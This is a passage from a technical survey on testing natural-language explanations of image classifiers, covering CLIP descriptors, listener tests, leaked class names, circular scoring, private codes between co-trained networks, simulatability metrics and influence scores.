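| Cat and dog breeds | 87.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 17.1% |
| Car models | 72.1% | 74.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 74.0% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Dishes | 78.7% | 85.4% | 65.0% | 40.4% |

Dishes are the exception, perhaps because their descriptions list ingredients, and CLIP can match an ingredient's name to a picture much as it matches a class name.

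Another way to test where the accuracy comes from is to keep the class name and make the description false. Buettner and Kovashka (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, replaced the adjectives in GPT-3's descriptions with random ones, so a toucan could be described as a pink bird. Accuracy on a newer set of ImageNet pictures hardly changed with lists of descriptors, but fell by 4.1 points with one-sentence descriptions, which contain more adjectives. Replacing the class names with "object" lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points.

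With the name still in the text, CLIP could get the right answer whatever the adjectives were, so the result doesn't show how CLIP would treat false adjectives in a text without a name. A tester who wants to know that should remove the name first. The tester should also read a sample of the altered texts, because some will be true by accident. When Buettner and Kovashka randomly changed captions of everyday photographs, about 8% of the altered captions they checked were still reasonably correct.

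Baron and colleagues removed names in two passes. A language model replaced each name with a general word, such as "bird" for the rhinoceros auklet, and a program then searched for variants with different capitals or spacing. Many bird names are also descriptions, however. The 2016 speaker justified the label "yellow-breasted chat" with "a yellow breast and a grey head and back". A listener that chooses from a list of names can match "yellow breast" with "yellow-breasted" from the wording alone. Deleting the phrase would prevent this but would penalise the speaker for mentioning a useful feature, so it is better to have the listener choose from numbered photographs instead of names.

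Photographs can leak names too. Menon and Vondrick used CLIP to search for pictures of the Ever Given, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. When they searched by name alone, CLIP found only one picture of it, and that picture showed the name written on the ship.

### Random words and the effect of averaging

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the descriptors had to mean anything. Their method, WaffleCLIP, kept the class names but replaced the descriptors with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters.

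| Text after the class name | Average over eight datasets | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 51.28% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for that class | 58.56% | 52.47% |
| Randomly chosen descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16% | 52.64% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 52.38% |

On CUB, descriptors that were the same for every class did as well as the descriptors written for each species, even though they cannot distinguish one class from another. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptors beat the random text by only 0.2 and 0.6 points on average.

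Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. CLIP's score for a class depends partly on the exact wording around the name, and averaging over many wordings reduces this effect. Suppose the correct species' score would be 0.02 higher than its closest rival's without this effect, and a single wording adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each score. With one wording per species, the correct species scores higher 68% of the time. With 30 wordings and independent errors, the standard deviation of each average falls to 0.03/√30, or about 0.005, and the correct species scores higher more than 99% of the time. Real wordings contain the same name and have similar errors, so the actual gain is much smaller, about one point.

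When Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of averaging over all its descriptors, accuracy fell. If CLIP used the descriptors' content well, choosing the best match should have raised accuracy.

The same effect can distort a listener test. A speaker that writes 30 sentences about a bird may beat one that writes only one because the listener averages more scores, so every speaker should supply the same number of texts. The random words worked only next to a class name, so they do not prove that GPT-3's descriptors are meaningless. Without names, GPT-3's descriptors were right 155 times as often as guessing on ImageNet, while random text could do no better than guessing.

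Two sets of texts can thus have nearly the same accuracy even when only one of them describes anything. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a way to tell them apart. They remove the class names, pool the descriptors of all classes and use CLIP to score every picture against every descriptor, giving each picture a list of scores. They then find each picture's nearest neighbours twice, once from these lists and once from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without text. The alignment score is the share of neighbours that both searches find. If 4 of a picture's 10 nearest neighbours appear in both searches, its score is 0.4.

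Descriptors that capture visible differences should put similar birds close together. On CUB, a second bird dataset and a set of small everyday pictures, random descriptors had much lower alignment than GPT-3's, despite comparable accuracy. However, plain class names had the highest alignment, so high alignment does not show that a text describes visible features. Alignment is also measured over a whole set of descriptors, so it cannot be used to check a single sentence.

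Lin and colleagues' other metric estimates how well a descriptor suits CLIP. For each descriptor, they find similar captions in a large public collection of web pictures, a stand-in for CLIP's training data, and average CLIP's scores for how well those captions match their pictures. Rare descriptors tended to score higher than common ones, perhaps because a word like "animal" fits too many different pictures. When a program repeatedly rewrote descriptors to improve classification, this metric and accuracy rose together on CUB. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the descriptors became more specific, but the program could also have found wording that suits CLIP and that another listener might not understand as well.

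### When the listener helped to produce the text

Scoring is circular if the listener that grades a text also helped train the speaker or choose the text. For example, the 2016 sentence classifier's scores had been used as the speaker's reward.

Even without training, selecting among candidate descriptions can raise a score a lot. Suppose a program generates 100 meaningless strings for each picture, and each string has a 1 in 200 chance of making the listener choose the right species. If the program selects a string that works whenever there is one, it succeeds for 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰ = 39% of pictures. An unrelated listener would be right 0.5% of the time on the selected strings.

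The attributes that Gare and colleagues chose with pictures have a milder form of this problem, because CLIP's scores determined the choice and CLIP also classified the pictures. They tested on new pictures, so the attributes do more than fit particular photographs, but some may still work only for CLIP. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) reports that well-selected descriptions can separate classes without the class names, but its method also selects them using feedback from the classifying model. To confirm that such phrases describe the classes, someone would have to test them on people or an unrelated model.

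The same overlap occurs in captioning. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) trains its captioner with a reward from a modified CLIP and uses CLIP to test whether the captions retrieve the right picture. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023), which builds a CLIP listener into its captioner, recommends testing with people and controlling for fluency.

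In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) warn about circularity in one of their own evaluations. Their system learns to find recurring parts of pictures, such as beaks and wheels, without using any text. It then names each part by comparing the part's visual features with 102,171 words and phrases and taking the closest. To test the names, they checked how often a name led back to the correct label, choosing from 20 kinds of everyday object and "background". The best version was right 61.5% of the time. But the same text encoder chose the names and ranked the labels, so they call the result "not an independent semantic judgment". In another test, 120 people saw examples of a part and had to find it in a new picture. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result does not depend on the text encoder, but it evaluates only the parts, not their names.

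### Private codes

Circular scores are most misleading when the speaker and the listener learn together. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), two networks played a reference game with pairs of similar cartoon scenes. One speaker learned only from whether the listener chose the right scene, and its messages were up to ten symbols long, drawn from a set of 100. After training, its listener was right 98% of the time, while people who received the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

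Such a code can grow out of chance differences. Suppose the speaker happens to send symbol 17 slightly more often for scenes with a tent. The listener then does better by choosing the tent scene when it receives 17, which rewards the speaker for sending 17 whenever there is a tent. Eventually both networks use 17 to mean "tent", though the symbol has no meaning to anyone else.

Training on human captions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out:

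| How the speaker learned | Right with its own listener | Right with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions first, then the listener's reward | 82% | 62% |
| Human captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Reward for choosing among a fixed captioner's sentences | 83% | 86% |

In the middle three rows, training changed how the speaker forms its messages. These three speakers did better than the plain captioner with their own listener but worse with people. The second row's speaker produced text such as "it is camping camping". The last row's speaker did best with people, probably because it could only choose among 20 sentences from a captioner with fixed weights.

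True and fluent sentences can also become a code. In another experiment, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only this choice, the speaker's own listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener improved to 96% but people fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one. The two networks had apparently learned to use the sentence to signal some other difference, such as the colour of the hat. Removing names, rating fluency and checking the facts would not detect this kind of code.

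A clearer sign of a private code is that the listener succeeds even when the message is wrong. In a toy game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), the listener reconstructed some objects correctly from incorrect descriptions.

Freezing the listener helps. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a frozen listener trained on human captions was a significant predictor of human success. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents words from changing meaning, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

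In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes so that a frozen listener could pick it out. They then tested the speaker on new pictures, both with this listener and with a held-out one.

| Speaker's vocabulary | Training listener | Held-out listener | Guessing |
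|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words and symbols from the game | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| About 51,000 words and word pieces | 94% | 36% | 33% |

The small-vocabulary speaker kept 82% of its advantage over guessing when paired with the held-out listener. The large-vocabulary speaker kept only about 4%, and only 1% of its output consisted of words from the game. Testing on new pictures with the training listener would have made the large-vocabulary speaker look better than the small-vocabulary one.

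Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's overconfidence. It often assigned high probability to one choice even when a string was unlike any in its training data, and the speaker learned which strings produced the right choice. To fix this, they trained the speaker with the average of 30 listeners, each trained on different data. If one listener gives the target a probability of 99% after a meaningless string and the other 29 give it a third, the average is only 36%, so the speaker gains little from a string that works on a single listener. Using the average closed the gap between training and held-out listeners, and the share of game words in the output rose to 48%.

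To apply this test to birds, the tester can split the human sentences in half by picture. One half trains the listener that supplies the reward, and the other trains a held-out listener that grades the text. Suppose human text scores 22% with both listeners, while the speaker's text scores 59% with the reward listener and 25% with the held-out one. Most of the speaker's lead over human text would then come from fitting the reward listener. The two listeners should also differ in design, since networks of the same kind may have the same quirks.

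### Listeners that already know the species

A held-out listener can still score well because of prior knowledge about the classes. A multimodal model trained on field guides will probably identify a red-winged blackbird from the phrase "red epaulets" alone, so its success doesn't show that a beginner could find the bird by looking.

Such a listener also rewards text about things that aren't visible in the photograph. A sentence about a bird's range or song might be enough to identify it. GPT-3's descriptors occasionally had this fault, for example when they described the taste and smell of a jackfruit.

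Replacing species names with numbered photographs makes this kind of knowledge less useful, but it also makes the task harder, and either effect could lower the score. Testing human sentences under both conditions helps to separate the two. Suppose the speaker's text scores 60% with species names and 30% with numbered photographs, while human text scores 40% and 35%. Human text loses only five points, so most of the speaker's 30-point loss is probably due to stock phrases that the listener had linked to the names.

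In a stricter version, the tester puts real names on the wrong photographs. Suppose the text is "a black bird with a red eye", and the tester has swapped the labels of the bronzed cowbird and the painted bunting. A listener that compares the text with the pictures will choose the cowbird's photograph, which is labelled "painted bunting". A listener that relies on what it has learned about the names will choose the photograph of the brightly coloured bunting, because it is labelled "bronzed cowbird".

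Classes that are new to the listener avoid this problem. Menon and Vondrick added pictures of the ship Ever Given and of Wordle, an online word game, to a set of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Both became well known only after CLIP was trained. CLIP found all the pictures of both classes when it searched with GPT-3's descriptors. With the names alone, it found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures, so the improvement came from the descriptions. But this is a small test of two visually unusual classes. The paper also reports adding five pictures per class, although a result of 10% requires at least ten.

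For birds, a tester could draw imaginary species by combining colours and shapes at random. Neither the speaker nor the listener could have read about them, and the tester would know every feature exactly. But drawings are simpler than photographs, so success with them would not guarantee success with real birds.

### Controls worked on one sentence

The 2016 text for the yellow-breasted chat shows what each control changes. After removing the name, the tester should compare each altered version with the unaltered description, using the same pictures and candidates.

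Results from shuffling the words need careful interpretation. Some listeners treat a sentence as an unordered list of words, as Baron and colleagues note of CLIP. Such a listener would give a shuffled description the same score, even though it uses the colours and parts in the description. It also could not tell a yellow breast and grey head from a grey breast and yellow head. If the score falls, the listener may be using the word order, or it may process the oddly formed sentence poorly.

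Giving each text to a wrong class should push accuracy below the guessing rate. If a listener normally names the right one of *N* classes with accuracy *a*, its errors are spread over the other *N* − 1. When the tester pairs each text with a wrong class at random, the expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − a)/(N − 1)

The sentence classifier identified the full 2016 model's text with 59.13% accuracy, so this is 0.4087/199, or about 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A clearly higher result means the listener is getting the answer from outside the text, perhaps from a file name or the order of the candidates.

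Comparing a speaker with a fixed text for each species tests whether the speaker's use of the photograph helps the listener. In 2016, the definition speaker came second on class rank without receiving any photographs, so a good class score alone is not evidence that a speaker used the photograph.

| Control | What the listener receives for the chat | If the score falls | If the score hardly changes |
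|---|---|---|---|
| Mask names | "a yellow breast and a grey head and back", with numbered photographs as candidates | The name helped, or the photographs made the task harder; human text can show which | The listener does not need the name |
| Shuffle words | "back a grey and breast head yellow and a" | Word order matters, or the odd form confuses the listener | The listener uses the words without their order |
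| Swap attributes for false ones | "a red breast and a white head and back" | The listener relies on the colours | The colours contribute little; look for another clue |
| Exchange attributes between parts | "a grey breast and a yellow head and back" | The listener links each colour to its part | The listener ignores which part has which colour |
| Swap texts between classes | The hooded merganser's text, "a black and white head with a large black beak" | This is the expected result; accuracy should be below guessing | The answer is leaking from outside the text |
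| Use a second listener | The original description, with a listener that had no part in training or selection | The text fits the first listener's quirks, or the second is weaker; human text can show which | The text works for more than one listener |
| Use a fixed text per class | The definition speaker's "a yellow belly and breast with a white eyebrow and gray crown" | The speaker's own text tells the listener more about the class than a standard one | The score gives no evidence that the speaker used the photograph |

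## Testing whether the text reflects the classifier's reasons

A program can pass a listener test without any information about how the classifier reached its decision. Suppose it stores one distinctive sentence for each of CUB's 200 species, such as "a black bird with a red eye" for the bronzed cowbird. For each picture, it looks up the classifier's predicted label and prints the matching sentence. If each sentence fits only one species, a careful listener recovers the predicted label every time, and the program gets the best possible scores, a mean rank of 1 and a top-1 accuracy of 100%.

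Suppose two classifiers give the same label for every test picture, but one relies on the birds' eyes and the other on the background. The lookup table prints the same sentences for both and gets the same perfect score. The sentences cannot be faithful to both classifiers, so the score doesn't show that they are faithful to either.

Real classifiers may well differ in this way. TEXTER, a method from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, looks for phrases that match what drove a prediction. For one photograph of a goldfish, it produced "bright orange coloration" for the networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. If these explanations are correct, no single stored sentence about goldfish would explain all three predictions.

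The 2016 definition speaker, which came second on class rank, was close to being a lookup table.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a similar program. They gave language models explanations of text classifiers, including one that assigns biographies to professions, and asked them to predict the classifiers' outputs. To stop the language models from doing the classification themselves, they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". They also added a baseline explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It outscored every other method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently, but they would be at least as able to use a revealed name.

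### Faithful text that misleads the listener

The opposite failure is also possible. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. Their method, FaithTrace, explains the label with "wetland habitat", and most of the classifier's training pictures of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands. If the background caused the mistake, a developer needs to know that.

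"Wetland habitat" would do badly in a listener test. The classifier's 1,000 classes include spoonbills, flamingos and bitterns, which also live in wetlands, so a listener who reads the phrase has little reason to choose the little blue heron over them. The phrase also leads the listener away from the jay. A tester who kept only high-scoring texts would discard this one and might replace it with "slate-blue plumage", which would hide the problem.

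The evidence that the background caused this mistake is suggestive but indirect, consisting of FaithTrace's own score for the phrase and a few training pictures. Pasting the same jay onto a woodland background and running the classifier again would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report such a test.

### Predicted or true label

A test of faithfulness should check whether the listener recovers the predicted label, because the true label may have played no part in the classifier's decision. Scores based on overlap with human text can instead favor explanations of the true label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the right answer is A but the model predicts B. People wrote their explanations for A, so a generated explanation will overlap more with the human text if it argues for A.

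Hase and colleagues say that the 2016 bird system explains the picture's label instead of the classifier's output. That fairly describes its training, where the reward depended on the correct species, but at test time the speaker received the predicted label.

When the classifier is right, its output matches the true label, so a reader can predict it by recognising the bird. The classifier behind the 2016 explanations was 84% accurate, so someone who knows birds and assumes the classifier never errs would correctly predict its output for 84% of pictures without reading any explanations. Only the other 16%, about 930 of the 5,794 test pictures, can show whether the reader has learned anything about this classifier.

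Poché and colleagues recommend including extra classifier mistakes in the test. In their experiments, the classifier got half the examples wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet language models that received only a description of the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Correctly classified examples contribute at most 50 points, so these models must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Different models evidently tend to misclassify the same examples. Before crediting an explanation, a tester should measure how well readers predict the mistakes without it.

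A lookup table that prints a fixed sentence for each predicted class can pass the retrieval test even on misclassified images. If the classifier calls a jay a heron, the table prints its heron sentence and the listener recovers "heron". An explanation of a mistake should also give the reason the classifier preferred the wrong class to the right one. TEXTER can be run for both classes. When a classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" as the evidence for the stick insect, which suggests that the network mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. It gave "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look" as the evidence for the water snake.

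### Simulatability and leaked labels

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, the observer sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input with its output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input.

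Forward simulation differs from the listener test in that the observer also has the picture. It has the same weakness, however, since an explanation that gives away the label makes the output easy to predict. Hase and colleagues designed a score to control for this, called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. They record whether the observer predicts the output correctly in three conditions:

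- from the input and the explanation together
- from the input alone
- from the explanation alone

An explanation's gain is 1 if the observer is right only with its help, −1 if the observer is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. If the observer can recover the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is

LAS = ½ × (average gain over leaking explanations + average gain over the others)

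Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these 80, the observer predicts 70 outputs correctly without the explanations and all 80 with them, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. For the other 20, the explanations reduce the number of correct predictions from 10 to 9, a loss of 5 points. The LAS is (12.5 − 5)/2, or 3.75 points, while the plain average gain over all 100 is 9 points. The LAS gives the two groups equal weight so that the leaking explanations don't dominate the result.

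This changed the results considerably on a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. The observer, a language model, predicted the output 92.3% of the time with explanations from one generator and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. But the generator's explanations mostly gave away the answer, and their LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations, with margins of about 4 points each.

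Human ratings would not have revealed this. In the same study, the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

The third condition, predicting the output from the explanation alone, is a listener test. Its success rate is the top-1 accuracy that the rest of this literature tries to raise, whereas Hase and colleagues treat it as something to control for. The contrast is sharpest in training. Hase and colleagues also trained generators with a reward, which for an explanation *e*, an input *x* and a model output *ŷ* is

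α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

The last term, the probability of the output given only the explanation, corresponds to the 2016 speaker's reward with a minus sign. This training had modest results. In one case, a version of it cut the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75%, but only one of the four changes in LAS it produced was statistically significant.

A good explanation can leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% to 97% of the human explanations in their two datasets do, and they do not consider those explanations bad. Class-discriminative sentences leak by design, which makes LAS awkward for bird explanations. If every text identifies its class, as with a perfect lookup table, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RORA* with test explanations that they had deliberately made to state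 the answer.

Later scores are meant to credit only what the text adds. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures the information in an explanation that neither the input nor the label already provides. Jiang and colleagues train an evaluation model to ignore words that reveal the answer. They find these words with a small model that reads only the explanation, then produce altered copies in which the same words point to other answers, so the words no longer help predict the correct one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, explanations that merely stated the answer scored 0.673 without this correction and 0.038 with it. Useful human-written facts scored 0.121 without it and 0.115 with it.

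Learning to ignore words that leak the answer works when those words are different from the informative ones, as in "the answer is true". In "a black bird with a red eye", the words that identify the cowbird might also describe what the classifier used. A method that learned to ignore "red eye" would discard the claim that needs testing.

Counterfactual simulation avoids the difficulty by telling the observer the label at the start. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it to test explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Another language model saw the description and the judgement, with or without the explanation, and predicted the first model's judgement of a patient who differed in at most two characteristics.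 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictor models got the answer wrong when given them.

Mayne and colleagues also included a control that suits the lookup-table problem, replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations led to better predictions, even when the other model was stronger, so those explanations contained information about the particular model, not just the answer.

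In a version for birds, the observer might learn that a classifier labelled a photograph a western grebe, and then see the same bird on dry land. An observer who has read "because it is on the water" should expect the label to change. A sentence from a lookup table adds no information beyond the label, which the observer already has. It could still help by luck if it mentioned a feature the classifier used, and swapping in another classifier's explanation would help to detect that. Ding and colleagues followed a similar logic, but without an observer, when they edited the features that vision-language models cited.

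Language models that replace human observers may make little use of the explanations. When Poché and colleagues left the class names visible, three different kinds of explanation barely changed the language models' predictions. For a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both scored 0.712. The language models apparently did the classification themselves, so a low gain may reflect the observer more than the text.

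### Starting from the classifier's features

Another approach is to build the text from the classifier's own features *z*, which have no words attached. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connected them to language through CLIP. They ran a large set of pictures through both the classifier's encoder and CLIP, and fitted a map

h(z) = Wz + b

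that brings the classifier's features for each picture as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same picture. Here *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map this simple so that it would not change the content of the features much. Once it is fitted, any phrase can be compared with the classifier's features by taking the cosine between *h*(*z*) and CLIP's vector for the phrase.

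When used as an explanation method, Text-To-Concept outputs the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. That phrase describes whatever is prominent in the features, whether or not it affected the label. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it output "cushions".

TEXTER tries to isolate the features that mattered before translating them. It has four steps.

1. It computes how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class's logit, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the average slope of the logit as all the activations rise from zero to their actual values. It keeps the six neurons with the largest contributions.
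2. It generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates those six neurons strongly.
3. It puts the concept image through the encoder and the map *h*.
4. It outputs the candidate phrases closest to the result.

For the cat, this gave "whisker spots". In some networks, single neurons respond to a mixture of things, so TEXTER can first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the features as a longer list in which few entries are active at a time. ViT, a transformer network, gave 11% of the concept images the same label as the original picture without the autoencoder and 99% with it. For ResNet-50, the share fell from 92% without it to 83% with it.

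The main evaluation of TEXTER compares the phrases with concept images that TEXTER itself generated, and TEXTER scores higher than Text-To-Concept. Text-To-Concept scores higher for all five networks when the phrases are compared with the original photographs. Each method does best on the images it was built to describe, so neither result shows which phrases are more faithful.

### FaithTrace's influence score

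FaithTrace asks how the logit of the predicted class would change if the features moved towards a phrase. Write *u* = *Wz* + *b* for the mapped features, *û* for *u* scaled to length 1, and *t̂* for CLIP's vector for the phrase, also scaled to length 1. The match between picture and phrase is the cosine

s = t̂ · u / |u|

The direction in which a small change of *u* raises *s* fastest is the gradient. By the quotient rule, it is

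(t̂ − s û) / |u|

The subtraction removes the part of *t̂* that already points along *u*, because making *u* longer does not change its angle to the phrase. Since *u* = *Wz* + *b*, the chain rule turns this into a direction for the classifier's own features:

v = Wᵀ(t̂ − s û) / |u|

Scaling *v* to length 1 gives *v̂*. Now move the features a small distance ε in this direction. The logit *g_c* of the predicted class changes by

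g_c(z + ε v̂) − g_c(z) ≈ ε ∇g_c(z) · v̂

The influence score, ∇g_c(z) · v̂, is the slope of the logit in the direction of the phrase. A positive score means that making the features more like the phrase would strengthen the prediction.

An example shows how the influence score depends on the classifier. Suppose there are two features, with values 3 and 4, and the map *h* leaves them unchanged. Then *û* is (0.6, 0.8). If the phrase's vector is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and *t̂* − *s û* is (0.64, −0.48), which scales to *v̂* = (0.8, −0.6). If the classifier's logit is twice the first feature plus the second, the score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the logit is the first feature plus twice the second, the score is 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4. The picture and the phrase are the same in both cases, so no listener could tell the two classifiers apart.

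Yamauchi and colleagues had two language models write about 130 candidate phrases for each picture, 100 from the class name alone and 30 from the picture and the class name. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the highest influence scores. The table shows the results for each method's first choice on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the classifier. "Wrong sign" is the share of phrases with a negative score.

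| Method | Mean influence score | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

### How much the influence scores prove

FaithTrace's lead in this table is almost guaranteed, because it chooses phrases by the same score that the table reports. If each of the roughly 130 candidates had an independent 14.5% chance of a positive score, as the first row suggests, at least one would almost always be positive. FaithTrace's chosen phrase has the wrong sign only when every candidate does, so the 3.6% measures how often the list contained no suitable phrase.

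The other rows are more informative, since neither Text-To-Concept nor TEXTER uses the influence score. Isolating the important neurons seems to help for ResNet-50. It did not help for DINO ViT-S/8, where TEXTER had the wrong sign for 62.5% of pictures and Text-To-Concept for 48.7%.

A negative score is also weaker evidence against a phrase than it looks. In the two-feature example, the first feature counts in favour of the class because the second classifier gives it a positive weight. The score is negative only because moving towards the phrase reduces the second feature, which has a larger weight. This trade-off may explain why 85.5% of random candidates have the wrong sign. The language models wrote all of them to suit the class, and most of the typical features of a goldfish, for example, are unlikely to count against the class "goldfish".

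The score measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not whether the feature is present in the picture. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the cowbird logit for each unit of redness in the eye. If a leaf hides the eye, redness is zero and contributes nothing to the prediction, but the slope is still 2, so "red eye" could have a high influence score even though no red eye is visible. In ResNet-50, the head is linear, so the slopes with respect to the features are the same for every picture of a given class, and the picture affects the score only through the direction *v̂*. Since most candidate phrases come from the class name alone, nothing in the procedure rules out phrases that are false of the picture. TEXTER's first step handles this better because it multiplies the slope by the activation, so an inactive neuron scores zero.

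A higher logit need not mean a more secure prediction either, because making the features more "feathery" might raise the logits of all birds together. Yamauchi and colleagues address this with a second measure, based on the margin between the predicted class and the second-ranked class. They move the features by 1% to 32% of their length, both towards the phrase and away from it, and record how the classifier's confidence changes. For ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top-ranked phrases changed the confidence about three times as much as TEXTER's when the features moved towards the phrase, and about twice as much when they moved away. This is better evidence that the phrases affect the decision, but the test moves the features along the same direction *v̂* that FaithTrace used to choose the phrases.

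The scores therefore depend on the map to CLIP. If the map confuses wetlands with the colour grey, a score for "wetland habitat" may actually measure greyness. Moayeri and colleagues found that the map worked surprisingly well, and the mapped features were sometimes more accurate than CLIP's own for recognising colours. On a set of pictures with labelled attributes, however, a picture with a given attribute scored higher than one without it only about 80% of the time. Yamauchi and colleagues checked some of their directions by generating pictures whose features lay further along them. For "vibrant blue plumage", the result showed blue, feather-like textures. These are a few selected examples, but they do test whether a direction matches its phrase.

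### Covering parts of the picture

A more direct way to test an explanation is to cover the part of the picture it mentions and run the classifier again. If the label was due to the bird's eye, hiding the eye should lower that label's logit. This test needs no map from the classifier's features to words.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) tested their method this way in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. The method starts with the ten neurons in a ResNet-18 that contributed most to a prediction. Another program describes each neuron in a few words, based on the training pictures that activate it most, and the method records where in the classified picture the neuron was active. GPT-4 then turns these notes into a paragraph. For a photograph labelled "lakeside", for example, the paragraph mentions water in the lower half and mountains in the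 upper half.

People read each explanation and used white rectangles to cover the parts of the picture it referred to, up to half of the picture's area. The predicted label changed for 88% of the pictures, compared with 60% and 50% for two methods that write captions or answer questions about pictures. In a second test, people read an explanation and picked up to five matching neurons from a list of descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off. This changed 66% of the labels, compared with 19% and 20% for the other two methods.

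The second experiment is a listener test in which readers have to recover the classifier's reasons instead of the class. A lookup table keyed to the label could pass it only if the same neurons mattered for every picture of a class. The comparison with the other methods is slightly uneven because the GPT-4 text is based on the same neuron descriptions that appeared in the list, so readers could match the wording. The high figures for covering parts of the image also call for some caution, since the classifier was only 41.4% accurate and its predictions may have been easy to change. Even ordinary captions led people to cover something that changed the label at least half the time.

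A more serious problem is that GPT-4 is instructed to leave out any detected object that does not fit the class, such as animal heads in a picture labelled "dentist", and never to mention what it left out. If the classifier did rely on an irrelevant object, this filtering for plausibility would remove the evidence and hide the kind of mistake that a developer most needs to find.

Covering has limits that better instructions would not fix. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "snake body" and "scaly texture" refer to almost the same pixels, so covering those pixels cannot show which one mattered. Covering a cowbird's eye can show that the eye matters but not that its redness does. Recolouring the eye would be a better test. Relations between parts, such as a bill longer than the head, are hard to cover at all. A white rectangle is also unlike anything in most training pictures, so the classifier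 may react to the rectangle itself.

An automatic version of the test, reported for TEXTER, barely distinguishes between methods. A program found the region that matched each phrase, and the researchers gradually added these regions to a blank image while recording the probability of the predicted class. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.490, Text-To-Concept 0.481 and randomly chosen phrases 0.482.

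In *Faithful Attention Explainer*, Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024) tested bird explanations without covering any part of the image. They used Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the regions that most affected a prediction, and found the bird part nearest to the hottest point. They then checked whether the generated sentence named that part and how well its wording for the part matched the human descriptions. Their system scored 39.4 out of 100 on CUB, which suggests that its sentences often omitted or misdescribed the part that mattered most. The score rose to 44.3 when they also used the heat map to guide the writing, but they were then using the same map to produce the text and to grade it.

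### Reading the two results together

A listener test and a test of influence measure different things, so the tester should run both on the same texts. In the table below, the listener succeeds by recovering the predicted label. The best way to measure influence is to change the picture itself, for example by recolouring an eye or replacing a background, because the result then doesn't depend on CLIP or on the score that selected the phrase. The grebe and cowbird examples are hypothetical. The two phrases for the jay are real outputs, from FaithTrace and Text-To-Concept, and are placed in the table based on FaithTrace's scores of 0.059 and −0.009.

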